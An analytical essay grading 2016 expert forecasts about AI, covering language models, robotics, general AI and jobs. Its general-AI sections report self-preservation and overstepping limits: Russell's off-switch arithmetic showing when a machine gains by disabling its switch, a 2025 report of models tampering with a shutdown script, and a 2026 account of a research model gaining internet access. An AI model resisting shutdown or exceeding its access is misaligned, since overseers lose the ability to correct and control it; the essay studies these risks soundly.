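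### "Careful, unique construction"

The reason is that the panel assumed AI systems are tailored to particular tasks, and that each application needs years of research and "a careful, unique construction". It stated this premise in both its summary and its overview. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, and the panel also used it to explain why progress was uneven across its eight domains.

The tutoring systems of the time show what such construction involved. One of the methods the panel mentioned, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps an estimate *p* of the chance that a student has mastered a given skill. After a correct answer the program updates the estimate to

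*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

where *s* is the chance that a student who knows the skill slips up, and *g* is the chance that one who doesn't know it guesses correctly. With *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 0.75. The program then adds a little for what the student learned from the exercise. It works, but someone has to divide the subject into skills, write exercises for each and estimate these numbers from students' answers. A tutor built for fractions is no help with French.

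A language model starts from a task that nobody has to label. Its developers take a huge body of text and train a network to predict each piece of a word, *x*ₜ, from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually came next. The text itself supplies the right answers. Much of what people know helps with this guessing game. Grammar helps, but so does knowing the capital of Peru, how a proof by contradiction usually goes, or which bracket closes a line of code. One training run therefore picks up the beginnings of many skills.

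Developers and users can then adapt the model in two main ways:

- **Prompting.** The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. The weights stay the same. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic this way.
- **Light further training.** The developer continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. This need not touch the whole network. In a technique called low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes a large grid of weights and learns a small correction made from two thin grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a correction of rank 8, that means learning 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

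Developers no longer have to build each new application from scratch. A shared model still takes years of specialised research, but thousands of applications use it.

The premise partly holds. A hospital still has to connect a model to its records, test it on its own patients and satisfy regulators, and a car still needs sensors, maps and extensive road testing. But the premise failed well before 2030 for applications whose main difficulty was understanding and producing text.

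The panel could reasonably have written that the premise might not last, but hardly that language models would end it. In 2016 researchers were already using transfer learning to adapt image-recognition networks to new tasks. The panel knew of the idea. It cited a study of medical scans with "transfer learning" in its title, and suggested in its chapter on public safety that better transfer might help systems cope with new emergencies. However, there was little evidence for transfer in language until 2018.

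The Royal Society's group set out the same limits more carefully. It wrote that people are good at carrying ideas from one kind of problem to another, and that this remained hard for computers. Machines also lacked common sense, so when they failed they might fail in "a serious or brittle manner". The group called these limitations of *existing* approaches and allowed that research might overcome some of them, so it made no forecast that the success of the language models could disprove. Its warning about brittle failure has held up, because today's chatbots still make confident mistakes that no sensible person would make.

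### More data or more knowledge?

Most of these groups expected much of the next advance to come from adding knowledge or structure to AI systems. AI100's panel predicted that some traditional forms of AI would re-emerge as researchers accepted the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn everything from data. Pan expected machines to combine data with explicit knowledge, which would make them more general and easier to explain. Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017), in a review co-written with Pan, *Challenges and opportunities*, described a shift from purely data-driven models to ones with structured rules of logic, which they thought would lead towards general AI. In the AAAI roadmap, Gil and Selman called for shared, machine-readable stores of world knowledge and for research on combining separately built abilities.

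The largest gains came from scaling. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, the quantity in the formula above, falls smoothly as computing power *C* grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. Larger models could also do tasks at which smaller ones failed.

This result came after all the reports, so it can't be held against them, but some earlier evidence can. Researchers at Baidu described similar regularities for language, images and speech in December 2017, and Google researchers released BERT, a pretrained language model that others could adapt to many tasks, in October 2018, a month before the roadmap's first workshop. AI100's panel had less evidence to draw on. It wrote that AI would advance gradually, but added that small improvements in methods, computing power or data could "occasionally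 lead to novel, game-changing applications", a description that fits ChatGPT very well.

Gil and Selman saw industry as driven by practical, near-term work and universities as the place for many fundamental questions. They warned that without answers to those questions, industry's applications would "bring limited innovations". In fact, companies did much of the basic work on language models themselves, with computing power that few universities could afford. The roadmap was right, however, that the resources behind AI were still growing and that development would probably speed up.

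Pan's article mixes good and bad guesses. He discussed Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter human common sense into a computer by hand, and concluded that machines should instead acquire knowledge automatically from their surroundings. Language models do something close to that with text. He also expected systems that would work across text, images, sound and video, which the leading models now do, and systems able to read and recombine human knowledge. But Japan's costly attempt in the 1980s to build a new kind of intelligent computer had failed, and he inferred from this that software should drive AI, with hardware in a supporting role, which underestimated how many chips AI would need.

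The expectation that older, logic-based methods would return was partly right. Many current systems use a neural network to propose an answer and a conventional program to check it. AlphaGo had already combined networks with a search procedure, as AI100's panel noted. But formal logic now serves mainly to test what the networks produce rather than to store knowledge.

### Code and mathematics

AI100's panel did not predict that AI would write software. Its report mentioned programming as something for children to learn with toy robots, or for online courses to grade. It mentioned theorem proving chiefly as an older line of research that was getting less attention. The panel also quoted a list of abilities, including proving mathematical theorems, in which human intelligence had no match for versatility.

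Ten years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2021 GitHub launched Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2025 several companies offered coding agents, which can edit many files, run the tests and try again when the tests fail.

The change in mathematics is even larger. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

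AI progressed quickly in code and mathematics partly because a computer can often check the result. It can test a program, or verify that a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from the axioms. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a problem many times, check each attempt automatically, and adjust the model's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the method that AI100's panel had credited for much of AlphaGo's success. Failed attempts at a proof only use some electricity, whereas a self-driving car that gets a left turn wrong can kill someone.

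Very little of this was visible in 2016, so the panel deserves little blame for not discussing programming. It was less prudent in naming complex reasoning as an area where people would likely keep an advantage, because AlphaGo had won only months earlier.

### Did they overrate robots and underrate text?

AI100's panel made the two largest errors. It was far too optimistic about how quickly self-driving cars would spread, and it did not foresee that a single model trained on text could do so many tasks. Both errors fit the view that the panels expected too much of machines in the physical world and too little of machines that work with text, code and mathematics.

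The pattern holds less well as a general rule. The panel's forecasts about household robots were cautious and mostly right, as was Pan's view of humanoids. The overestimate in the physical world was mainly about vehicles. Among the digital tasks, the panel was about right on conversation and media tools, while Pan and the Royal Society's group overrated Watson.

Radiology is an exception to the pattern of digital tasks changing faster than physical ones. Reading a scan is a purely digital task with plenty of data, yet it has changed slowly, much as driving has. In both, a mistake can injure someone and may go unnoticed until it does. In mathematics and programming, a machine can catch many mistakes immediately, and in casual conversation most mistakes do little harm. The harm an undetected error can do distinguishes the fast cases from the slow ones better than whether the task is digital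 or physical. It doesn't explain household robots, however, where unreliable and expensive hardware was enough to slow progress.

### The grades

The table gives each main claim one of the five grades, as of December 2026. Claims that run to 2030 also have a remark on whether the evidence so far supports them.

| Claim | Panel or author | Horizon | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | AI100 | "Soon", read as ten years | Wrong | Five major US cities in 2025, about ten expected in 2026 |
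| Cars will drive better than people | AI100 | 2030 | Partly right | True of Waymo's cars where they operate |
| Traffic jams and parking problems will become obsolete | AI100 | 2030 | Still open | Very unlikely to come true |
| Drones, self-driving trucks and stair-climbing robots will deliver purchases | AI100 | 2030 | Partly right | Drones and trucks work in a few places |
| Quadcopters will not be a common means of transport | AI100 | 2030 | Still open | Likely to come true |
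| Home and service robots will stay confined to narrow uses | AI100 | "Foreseeable future" | Right | Most are still single-purpose machines |
| Research on robot handling will be applicable at home | AI100 | About 2025 | Partly right | On sale, but with human help |
| Unmanned vehicles will stay ahead of humanoid robots | Pan | None given | Right | Driverless taxis carry the public; humanoids are only starting |
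| Software will help to sort and double-check medical scans | AI100 | 2030 | Right | Many approved products do this |
| Radiology will not be fully automated | AI100 | 2030 | Still open | Likely to come true |
| Machine learning will do well at finding patterns in medical data | Royal Society | 2022–2027 | Right | Strongest on narrow tasks such as eye disease |
| Watson is changing cancer treatment | Pan | Present tense | Wrong | IBM sold most of the business |
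| AI tutoring will expand substantially | AI100 | 2030 | Right | General chatbots did most of it |
| Cities will rely heavily on AI for surveillance and predictive policing | AI100 | 2030 | Still open | Use varies widely, and some cities have dropped predictive policing |
| Dialogue with machines will become more human-like | AI100 | 2030 | Right | Happened by 2022 |
| Amateurs will have tools for high-quality media | AI100 | 2030 | Right | The tools now do more than the panel described |
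| Each application needs years of research and unique construction | AI100 | Premise for 2030 | Wrong | One model now serves many tasks |
| People will keep an edge in complex reasoning and creative work | AI100 | None given | Wrong | AI has settled an open problem in mathematics and composes on request |
| Traditional AI will re-emerge | AI100 | 2030 | Partly right | It returned mainly as a way to check answers |
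| Adding rules and knowledge to learning will make AI general and explainable | Zhuang and colleagues | None given | Partly right | AI became more general mainly through scaling, and is still hard to explain |
| AI will work across text, images, sound and video | Pan | None given | Right | The leading models do |
| Machine learning could bring a step change in products and services | Royal Society | 2022–2027 | Untestable | "Could", with no measure of a step change |
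| AI development and deployment will accelerate | Gil and Selman | None given | Right | Both did |
| Industry will innovate little without answers to foundational questions | Gil and Selman | 20 years | Partly right | The questions mattered, but companies answered many themselves |

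## How did the panels treat general AI?

AI100's panel and the Royal Society's group both pictured AI as a collection of specialised systems, so neither had much reason to expect one machine that could match people at most things. No panel predicted general AI within the period it considered. AI100's panel denied that AI was an imminent threat and doubted that superhuman robots were possible. The Royal Society's group looked only a short way ahead, so general AI hardly came up, while JASON told the Pentagon that general AI mattered little to its work. Only an IEEE committee wrote a chapter on making general AI safe.

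### What the panels told readers

AI100's panel made three claims that are easy to confuse. In its summary, the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It then wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. In the overview, two pages later, it went much further, writing that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

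Someone could accept that AI was no imminent threat and still expect general AI in 2050. The claim about long-term goals concerns only one property, which many people think would make a capable machine dangerous. The claim about what is possible has no date, so it covers all future time, although the panel was asked to look only as far as 2030.

That last claim also fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence. In its chapter on definitions, the panel put thermostats, calculators, Go programs and animal brains on one spectrum, and wrote that a calculator differs from a human brain only in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". If those are the only differences, and engineers can increase each of them, it is hard to see why progress would stop at the human level. The panel might have answered that engineers would run short of energy or data, or hit some other practical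 limit, but it gave no argument either way.

The sentence was the overview's only answer to whether AI could ever surpass people, and the panel was writing for the public and for governments. The sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", so the panel may have meant only that a robot species like the one in the *Terminator* films was impossible. AI100 kept the sentence when it later put the overview online with annotations from 2021, as *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016).

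Journalists repeated the panel's reassurance. GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years, which extended the panel's "near future" to the full period the panel considered.

No chapter of the Royal Society's report is about general AI. The working group did call for research on making learning systems robust, secure and easier to understand, which would also help with more general systems. The IBTimes UK article *Will robots take over our jobs?* presented the report as an antidote to fear-mongering and listed among the report's messages that humans will "always be in control". This is weak evidence of what the working group believed, because it is a journalist's paraphrase and the group was looking only ten years ahead.

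JASON discussed general AI directly but gave it little weight. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the scientists called claims of an existential threat "uninformed" at best, and wrote that human-like AI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". That was reasonable advice for a department then buying software to sort drone footage. The advice has aged less well since mid-2025, when the department gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each for work with their general-purpose models.

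The scientists made a worse mistake about methods when they expected the techniques behind the recent successes, chiefly deep learning, to contribute only a little to general AI. Scaled up, those techniques have since produced the most general systems anyone has built. JASON also described general AI as able to sustain "long-term goals and intent", nearly the same words that AI100's panel had used four months earlier. William Press belonged to both groups, which may explain the similar wording and is another reason not to count the two reports as independent opinions.

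The Australian Council of Learned Academies wrote mostly about narrow AI in its 2019 report. Toby Walsh co-chaired the report's working group. His earlier essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near* argued against a runaway increase in machine intelligence but didn't deny that machines might reach the human level. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a workshop in Rome in 2016 called *Power and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. The academy's members included Stephen Hawking, but talks at a workshop can't show what the academy as a whole expected.

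Six weeks after AI100's report, the White House science office published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which dealt with general AI briefly and without alarm. The office thought general AI was at least decades away and should have little effect on current policy, but it still recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of general AI and had sent the office a submission, called the result very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

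### The chapter that IEEE left out

The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) had eight chapters, each by a separate committee, and one covered general AI and superintelligence. That chapter's committee gave no date for either. It argued that if systems become much more capable, mistakes in the goals people give them will do more damage. For example, a system might seize control of its reward signal, behave badly in conditions unlike those of its training, or do harm while trying things out. The committee also cited the argument that a capable system will by default gather resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any goal.

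The committee thought safety would be difficult to add late, and gave an example from the C programming language. The designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, which would have used slightly more memory. As a result, a carelessly written program can write past the end of the space set aside for the text. The choice became very hard to reverse, and attackers have exploited this flaw for decades.

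The committee therefore wanted designs that would be safe even without restraints such as sealed test environments and tripwires, which it regarded as a backup. It wanted systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let their operators shut them down or change them. It proposed that review boards follow a project from its beginning and agree beforehand on what would trigger a special review, such as a system doing far better than expected, improving itself rapidly or failing to be corrigible. It also wanted researchers who thought their laboratory was careless to be able to tell the wider field without fear of retaliation.

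Much of this now looks like ordinary good practice, but the chapter is poor evidence of what engineers in general believed in 2016. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired its committee, and both organisations work to reduce extreme risks from AI. The recommendations were also only "candidates", published for comment.

IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on the draft and issued a second draft in 2017. Its summary now referred to "Alleged" general AI and attributed the claim of growing danger to "some theories". The editors seem to have distrusted a whole family of terms rather than singling out general AI, since the same summary mentions the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of machines. They kept a fairly strong warning that people probably cannot align every design for general AI with human interests. They also announced that members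 would vote on each recommendation before the final edition.

IEEE published the final edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019, six weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. None of its eleven chapters was about general AI. According to the acknowledgements, three committees' chapters, on general AI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual reality and similar technologies), were missing "for timing reasons", and IEEE might publish them later. This is plausible, since the final text needed votes and a review that the drafts had not, and the omission need not mean that IEEE rejected the subject. Still, an engineer who read only the final edition would have learned of general AI mainly from a list of committees.

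### The dispute of autumn 2016

Researchers responded to AI100's report within days, and a news story that gotcha! reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe* collected several reactions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the panel, said the report marked the field's coming of age and called the fearmongering "not based on any data". Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who studies autonomous weapons, welcomed a break from "the so-called experts of doom".

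The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but objected to the claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He called the claim controversial, and some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, agreed that AI was not an imminent threat. But he thought the panel's dismissal of people with long-term concerns implied that there was no long-term risk, and he disagreed with that.

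Etzioni soon offered his own data. AAAI had sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. AAAI gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
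| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates, not threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They also noted that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close, and that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. Bostrom had asked about harm in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More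 than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell's logic was plainly right, because a distant event can still be dangerous. But their data were no better than Etzioni's. Only 29 of the 100 researchers Bostrom surveyed had answered, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. AI experts have also promised many breakthroughs that they did not deliver.

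Etzioni's survey is more damaging to AI100's report than to Bostrom's book. Three-quarters of the fellows who answered thought superintelligence would arrive eventually. Months later, a panel that included Etzioni told the public that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Doubting superhuman robots is not the same as doubting superintelligence, since a robot also needs a body, and 59% of the fellows did not reply. But the fellows were senior members of the learned society from which AI100 had grown.

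In a short response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left their remaining disagreements for time to settle. In 2020 he proposed some warning signs that general AI might be near. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them: software that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought a machine passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities.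 Some of these signs are probably weaker evidence that general AI is near than Etzioni expected, though they may be the warning he had in mind.

### Russell's argument from the off switch

Russell set out his full case in the book *Human Compatible* (2019) and summarised part of it the same month in the article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. There he blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will be incomplete. The more capable the machine, the more harm it can do to whatever they left out.

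Many researchers had answered that people could always switch the machine off. Suppose that finishing its task is worth *V* to the machine, that its operator will switch it off first with probability *q*, and that disabling the switch costs the machine *c*. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − *q*)*V*. If it disables the switch, it gets *V* − *c*. So it does better by disabling the switch whenever

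*c* < *qV*

With *V* = 100, *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 2, the machine's expected value is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 98 if it disables it. This calculation doesn't require fear of death or a wish for power. Russell used the same reasoning against Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who had written that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in.

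Russell's remedy was to make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead regardless, the average result is 4. If it lets the owner stop the plan, and the owner stops only the bad version, the average is 7. A machine designed to serve its owner therefore does better by leaving its off switch working. But if the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, the average falls to 7 − 10*e*, and above *e* = 0.3 the machine would do better to ignore its owner. Nobody has shown how to build this kind of uncertainty reliably into a large language model.

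Rodney Brooks, another member of AI100's panel, had a different objection. He thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell replied that the machine might understand perfectly well and have no reason to care. That answer holds for the machine Russell describes, which has one fixed objective. It holds less clearly for today's models, which learn from human writing before their developers train them towards any goal, and which seem to pick up some human values from it. But the off-switch problem is real in at least a mild form. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some OpenAI models, while working through maths problems, tampered with a script that was about to shut them down. A few did so even after being told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, but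 a safe system should still pass them.

Russell fiercely attacked AI100's report. He wrote that, as far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against outsiders. Russell overstated the panel's claim, which was only that superhuman robots were "probably" impossible, but his complaint that it gave no argument or evidence is fair. The panel did want to calm the public, but it may just have let a careless sentence through in its haste.

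### In defence of the panel

The panel's defenders can point out that the word "imminent" was accurate, and that Russell himself agreed with it. If general AI lay beyond 2030, the panel's charge did not require it to discuss the subject. The panel did warn that people could use AI to do harm, and that biased data could lead to discrimination.

They can also argue that speculation about superintelligence would have drawn attention away from harms that were already happening. Editors prefer stories about killer robots to stories about unfair credit scores, so a page on human extinction might have taken most of the headlines. The panel also worried that a fearful public would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hold back work on safety. Researchers still tend to put nearer dangers first. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*,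 3% of the researchers surveyed chose out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. The question covered only each researcher's greatest worry, so the 3% leaves out any who worry about out-of-control AI but worry more about something else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic risks crowds out concern about immediate harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who had read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This evidence, which nobody had in 2016, weakens the crowding-out argument, but it doesn't settle whether governments or funders have attention to spare for both.

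The panel's charge would justify saying nothing about general AI, which is roughly what the Royal Society did. It can't justify a claim about what will ever be possible, because that goes far beyond 2030. The panel could have added a paragraph to its report of about 28,000 words saying, as the White House did, that general AI was probably decades away, that experts disagreed about its risks, and that some research on those risks would be sensible.

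### General AI in late 2026

General AI has not clearly arrived, but AI systems have become much more general than any panel expected and can work for longer without help. A typical agent is a language model inside a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and proposes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, then the loop repeats. In November 2026 *The Quantum Insider* reported that a system of this general type, built by the company Physical Superintelligence, had proved an important conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

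The companies that build the strongest models have become more worried about controlling them. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

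Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Hassabis had been a member of the Royal Society's working group. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Leading companies may gain from rules that burden newcomers, and describing a product as dangerously powerful can serve as advertising. These motives are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's pause, because the company lost eleven days of work on its best models.

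However, no AI system has caused a catastrophe on anything like the scale that Bostrom or Hawking feared, and many experts still expect general AI to take decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined general AI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2047.

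These dates assume that general AI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the figures imply a chance of roughly 20% (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039 and 40% by 2050. This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The definition is also demanding. A system that beat almost every lawyer and programmer but was a poor therapist would not meet it. The forecasters answered before the events of the autumn, but in the nine months since an earlier survey, experts and especially superforecasters had already come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040.

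Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the best current case for a slower transition in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a machine can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. Most respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey likewise doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general AI.

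Their argument has held up well for self-driving cars and radiology. It applies best to effects that depend on many people adopting a technology, and is less reassuring about dangers inside a laboratory, where a company can use a new model the day it finishes training, and where OpenAI's incident took place. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. Much of the present disagreement is about that prospect. Progress could speed up before other organisations have adapted if AI research turns out to be mostly checkable work, but the slower picture is more likely to be right if the research depends heavily on judging which questions are worth asking.

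### Grading AI100's claims

Each of AI100's claims has a narrow and a broad reading, and the grades depend on which one the grader picks.

| Claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | No catastrophe within a few years of 2016: right | None by 2030: still open |
| Machines with self-sustaining long-term goals are unlikely in the near future | Goals a machine adopts and keeps up by itself, by 2030: still open | Any goal a machine pursues for days without help: wrong |
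| Superhuman robots are not on the horizon | A robot population like those in films, by 2030: still open, likely to come true | Any machine far better than people at most cognitive tasks, by 2030: still open |
| Superhuman robots are probably not even possible | A robot population like those in films, ever: still open | Any such machine, ever: still open, but unsupported when written |

The panel was right that AI posed no imminent threat, since "imminent" can hardly mean more than a few years away. It deserves little credit for this, because hardly any informed person disagreed: Russell accepted the claim, and none of the fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years. The decade without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been as high as 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years would still have been 0.99¹⁰, or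 about 90%. Someone who began with even odds between "no risk" and "1% a year" should now put about 47% on the latter. The panel's claim was about 2016, so it doesn't settle whether AI is an imminent threat today. The staff whom Axios describes are worried about models that nobody had built when the panel wrote.

**No long-term goals.** The panel followed this claim with what it expected "instead" between then and 2030, so 2030 is a good date to judge it by. Today's agents can pursue a goal for days, but a person normally supplies it, and the surrounding software keeps putting it in front of the model. Whether such a system has "intent" depends on a definition the panel never gave. The claim is therefore still open, though it looks much less secure than in 2016. Where the goal comes from may matter less for people's safety than the panel's wording suggests, since in Russell's calculation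 a machine has reason to disable its off switch even if its goal came entirely from its owner.

**No superhuman robots, perhaps ever.** The panel's claim that superhuman robots were not on the horizon has held up so far. Its doubt that they are possible at all has no deadline, so it can be proved wrong if someone builds one but can never be proved right. Of everything the panels wrote about general AI, this doubt was the least justified at the time. The panel gave no argument for it, its own chapter on definitions suggested the opposite, and most of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey disagreed. The panel's charge didn't require it to address the question. Since then, machines have surpassed the best human Go players and settled mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades. Neither achievement proves that a machine can surpass people at everything, but both make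 a barrier at the human level harder to believe in.

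## What did they say about work, and were they right?

The panels had far more evidence about jobs than about general AI. For the 2018 review by the Royal Society and the British Academy, Frontier Economics gathered more than 160 documents and read 47 of them closely. The US National Academies dedicated a committee to the subject. Both groups concluded that AI would remove some jobs, create others and change many more, but declined to predict the net result.

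### Whose jobs?

AI100's panel expected AI to replace tasks before jobs in most lines of work, but its overview made an exception for taxi and truck drivers, whom AI was "poised to replace". In the chapter on employment, the panel wrote that AI might also affect radiologists and gardeners "in the not too distant future", and that software already did parts of the work of first-year lawyers. The panel thought machines were highly unlikely to take all human jobs within a generation.

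The panel was gloomier than the other groups about the longer term. It wrote that the share of workers who eventually lost well-paid "cognitive" jobs might be larger than the share who had lost factory jobs, and that most citizens might find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable life. It wanted an early debate about sharing the proceeds of AI, and mentioned a guaranteed basic income.

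The National Academies' *Information Technology, Automation, and the U.S. Workforce* gave no total for the jobs affected, although the charge to its committee, led by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, included considering the scale and timeframe. In their 2017 summary, the National Academies' experts expected self-driving vehicles to mature and spread over the next decade, "ultimately" reducing the need for taxi drivers and long-haul truckers. They thought better image recognition could affect radiologists, pathologists and security workers, and better reading software could affect paralegals. They still considered people better than computers at creative reasoning, non-routine manual work and empathy, and expected workers to need more creativity and interpersonal skill.

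In their review, the Royal Society and the British Academy judged that lower-paid and less-qualified workers faced the greatest risk. They listed transport, fast food, accounting, paralegal work and back-office work among the easier work to automate. They cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 46% of British workers with no more than GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, were at risk of automation, against 12% of graduates. They expected personal care and manual work in unpredictable places, such as gardening, to be safer. AI100's panel, by contrast, had named gardeners among those AI might soon affect. The British review also mentioned a minority view that the professions were vulnerable, because a client may care more about getting accurate legal advice than about who gives it.

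### 47% or 9%?

Most of the public argument was about one number. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. As the National Academies' committee explained, they began by labelling 70 occupations by eye. An occupation got a 1 if they thought a computer could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if at least one task was out of reach. They then trained a program on those labels and on an official database of job descriptions, and used it to give about 700 occupations a probability of automation. If *w*ⱼ is the share of workers in occupation *j* and *p*ⱼ is its probability, the headline figure is

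the sum of *w*ⱼ over all occupations with *p*ⱼ ≥ 0.7

so each occupation counts entirely or not at all.

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates because people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in the OECD's survey of adult skills only about a quarter of such clerks worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks that individual workers reported, then calculated a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a probability above 70%.

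In a made-up example, an occupation has 100 workers with an average automation probability of 75%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high risk because that average is above its 70% threshold. But if 30 of them do mostly routine work and have a probability of 95%, while the other 70 spend much of the day with people and have a probability of about 66%, only the 30 are above the threshold.

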